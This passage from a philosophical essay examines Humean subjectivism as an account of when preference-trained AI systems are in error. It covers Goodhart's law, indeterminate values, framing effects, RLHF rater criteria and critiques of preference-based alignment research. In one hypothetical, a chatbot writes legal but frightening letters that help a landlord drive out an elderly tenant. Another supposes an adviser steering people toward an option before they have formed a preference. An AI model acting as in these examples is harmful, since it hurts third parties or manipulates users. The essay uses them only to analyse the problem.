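Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about changing preferences. When people's preferences change because they have learned something or thought it through, an AI system can serve the better-informed ones. But people also change through drift, by choice, or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then, they say, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old. Nor, they add, is it obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. An objectivist can at least say that some changes are for the worse, whereas a Humean can say so only relative to somebody's desires, such as the listener's earlier ones or those of a sister who misses singing with her.

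### Faithful help with a harmful aim

Suppose a landlord wants to frighten an elderly tenant into leaving and asks a chatbot for letters that will do it without breaking the law. The chatbot writes them, the tenant moves out, and the landlord, who knew how frightened she would be, is delighted.

Judged by the landlord's own values, nothing has gone wrong. Gabriel draws on Hume to argue more generally that aiming an AI system at the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed would do little about preferences that harm the person or others. He thinks it would avoid many errors that come from ignorance or bad reasoning, but on Hume's view a fully informed person can still have any end at all, with the coherent Caligula as the extreme case.

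Some people who make harmful requests are less settled than this landlord. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might try to dissuade a person who wishes harm on someone out of anger. If the landlord had written in a rage, and cared far more about being a decent neighbour than about the flat, the letters would have frustrated one of his stronger desires. Hume would describe this as a violent passion prevailing over a calm one. A chatbot that asked him to wait a day before deciding would then be serving him, though the delay would not help the cold-blooded landlord, who has already thought it over.

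Two people can therefore make the same request and only one of them be in error. Gabriel lists several reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know about the harm, be addicted, discount the future steeply, or want to hurt themselves. On a Humean view, someone who does not know about the harm is easily shown to be in error. An addict may also be in error, if the habit defeats their other desires. Someone who wants the harm for its own sake, knows all about it, and wants nothing that it would spoil makes no error.

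The tenant, her friends and most of the public want to stop such letters, and their desires give them reason to. If the developers also wanted a chatbot that would refuse to write such letters, they made a means-end error, because their training did not produce one. A refusal would protect other people from the letter, but it would not correct a mistake by the landlord, who correctly believes that the letter will serve his ends.

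### What this means for Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail to track their target, so it applies only if there is a target. For Humeans, only people's desires, together with the facts, can determine what that target is.

Systems trained on expressed preferences often have a definite target that they can miss. Priya wanted a program that works, so her approval of the one with the bug was a poor proxy, and a longer test could show how often her approval was mistaken. The target may also be definite but hard to find out. If Leon values speed and accuracy in some fixed proportion, a reward model that gets the proportion wrong is in error, even if nobody can infer the size of the error from his choices.

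In other cases there may be no definite target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. After careful thought this person may find neither better, and not find them equally good either. Suppose that we score staying at 10 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving at 2 and 10. If freedom gets a weight of w and security 1 − w, the totals are

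w = 0.7: staying 7.6, moving 4.4  
w = 0.3: staying 4.4, moving 7.6.

Suppose also that the person's desires don't favour any weight on freedom from 0.3 to 0.7 over any other in that range. An AI adviser then recommends moving. This advice would be perfect if the weight were 0.3, but would fall short of the best by 3.2 if it were 0.7. Since nothing about the person settles which weight is right, for a Humean there is no fact about how far the advice falls short of the best.

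Some advice would still be wrong. Suppose a third country scores only 2 for freedom and 2 for security. Moving there scores 2 overall whatever the weight, which is between 4 and 5.6 less than the best option. Advice to move there would therefore definitely be a mistake, though the size of the mistake is indefinite. So a system trained on a proxy for someone's values can be in error even when those values are partly indeterminate, as long as its advice is worse than the best option under every weight they allow.

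What developers should do also depends on the kind of case. If they do not know what a user wants, they can ask, or give the user more of the facts and see what the user chooses. If the user's desires leave the matter open, asking will not uncover an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant would then help the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. They worry that a system built to treat one option as best might steer people towards it before they have formed a preference. People who settle in the new country may well come to prefer it, and the system's advice will then look as if it had been right from the start.

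Something similar happens when people's choices depend on how the options are worded. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. A patient may have no false belief about the odds. If her other desires do not settle whether she should have the treatment, a reward model trained on her choices under one description is no less accurate about what she wanted than one trained on her choices under the other.

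The streaming service raises a further difficulty because its listener has definite tastes in January and different ones in December. Playing dance music is 5 worse than playing folk songs by her January tastes and 8 better by her December tastes. The developers can choose which tastes to aim at, and whether they then succeed is a matter of fact. But that choice depends on what the developers want, unless the listener herself has a desire about which of her tastes should count. When a group's majority preferences go in a circle, as Dora, Emil and Faye's do, someone else also has to choose the target.

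An objectivist will think that this excuses developers too easily. If the folk-song lover has lost something of real value, the service failed her, however happy she is in December. A Humean has to deny this further failure, but can add that the service may still have failed people who wanted her to keep singing. It may also have failed its own developers, if they set out to give listeners what they already liked.

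### Are preferences the wrong standard?

Several critics think preferences are the wrong target for AI developers. Gabriel compares six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their informed preferences, their objective interests, and moral values. King Midas illustrates the problem with instructions, since he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel finds three problems with revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, they want things that harm others, and they adapt to bad conditions by wanting less.

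A Humean can deal with some of the harm people do themselves by correcting their beliefs, and would resist malicious preferences for the sake of the people they threaten. The problem of adaptation, which Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is harder for a Humean. Suppose a girl in a poor village does not want to go to school. If she wrongly thinks no school would take her, somebody can correct that belief. But Gabriel says that such people may "mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for". A Humean cannot treat a belief about what she is *entitled* to as an ordinary mistake of fact, because it is closer to what Hume called a mistake of right, which presupposes a standard of right and wrong. If she knows what school would be like and what it would lead to, and still does not want to go, a Humean who wants to send her has to rely on what she will want later or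 on what other people want for her.

Gabriel's proposal is less opposed to Humean subjectivism than his criticisms suggest. He wants developers to align AI with principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He also points out that, whether or not objective values exist, developers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value. A Humean can support fair principles because most people want to live on terms that others will accept. And a Humean account of error does not imply that AI systems should give people whatever they prefer, because people may have good reason to stop a system from helping someone who is not mistaken.

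Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are not basic, because people construct their rankings of options from values such as honesty, beauty and health. An AI system that learns only the rankings will have no basis for extending them to new cases. This is a sound criticism of reducing what a person values to a single score, but it has little force against the kind of Humean view that Williams held. What Williams calls a person's motivational set includes habits of evaluation, loyalties and projects, and choices are only evidence of these. The two views still differ over the source of reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for reasons that do not come from desire, while a Humean holds that honesty gives a person a reason only because she cares about it.

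They also point out that raters in RLHF seldom report what they themselves want. Developers ask them which answer follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, and they judge the answers by that criterion. Similarly, a judge at a dog show may award the prize to a breed she would never want to own. So a rater who calls a harmful answer harmless has misapplied the criterion, not mistaken her own desires. This refines the Humean account, because the "expressed preferences" in the data often are not preferences. A Humean will add that the criterion matters only because somebody wants answers that meet it.

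Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a *good assistant*, who does not presume to know what people want, respects their values, and may refuse to harm others. A Humean can understand this ideal the way we understand a good knife. Whether a knife is good depends on what people want it for, so one that suits a surgeon is no use for cutting bread. Most people want assistants that will not help their neighbours to hurt them, so a good assistant refuses the landlord. An objectivist will ask whether obedient assistants that would do anything would be good if everyone came to want them. The Humean would have to say yes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may not be able to avoid this answer entirely, since they want society to settle the ideal collectively.

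Smart and colleagues criticise research practice in their review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, which means looking for the option with the highest score on a single scale. They chose the papers from works that cite four influential ones, three of which are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so the prevalence of preferences is not surprising. Their readers also agreed only weakly about whether a given paper defined values (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, although a strong reliance on preferences is hard to doubt.

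Smart and colleagues trace this reliance to economics, and object that it treats people as self-interested individuals with fixed desires that can be measured on one scale. Humean subjectivism makes none of these assumptions. Hume thought that people care about others, and a Humean can accept that desires change, conflict and sometimes cannot be compared. Smart and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of the papers did not specify which groups of people an AI system should take its values from. A Humean should find this at least as troubling as they do, because nobody can tell whether a system has gone wrong without knowing whose desires it was supposed to serve.

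They recommend anthropology as an alternative and quote David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some form that their society recognises. This view still makes value depend on people's attitudes, but it gives more weight to shared practices than most Humeans do. Suppose that a village has held the same festival for 300 years. A Humean can say that an AI system planning the village's budget would make a serious mistake if it looked only at ticket sales and cut the festival, overlooking how much it means to the people who put it on. But if nobody cares any longer about the festival, or about anything that depends on it, a Humean has no grounds for calling the cut a mistake.
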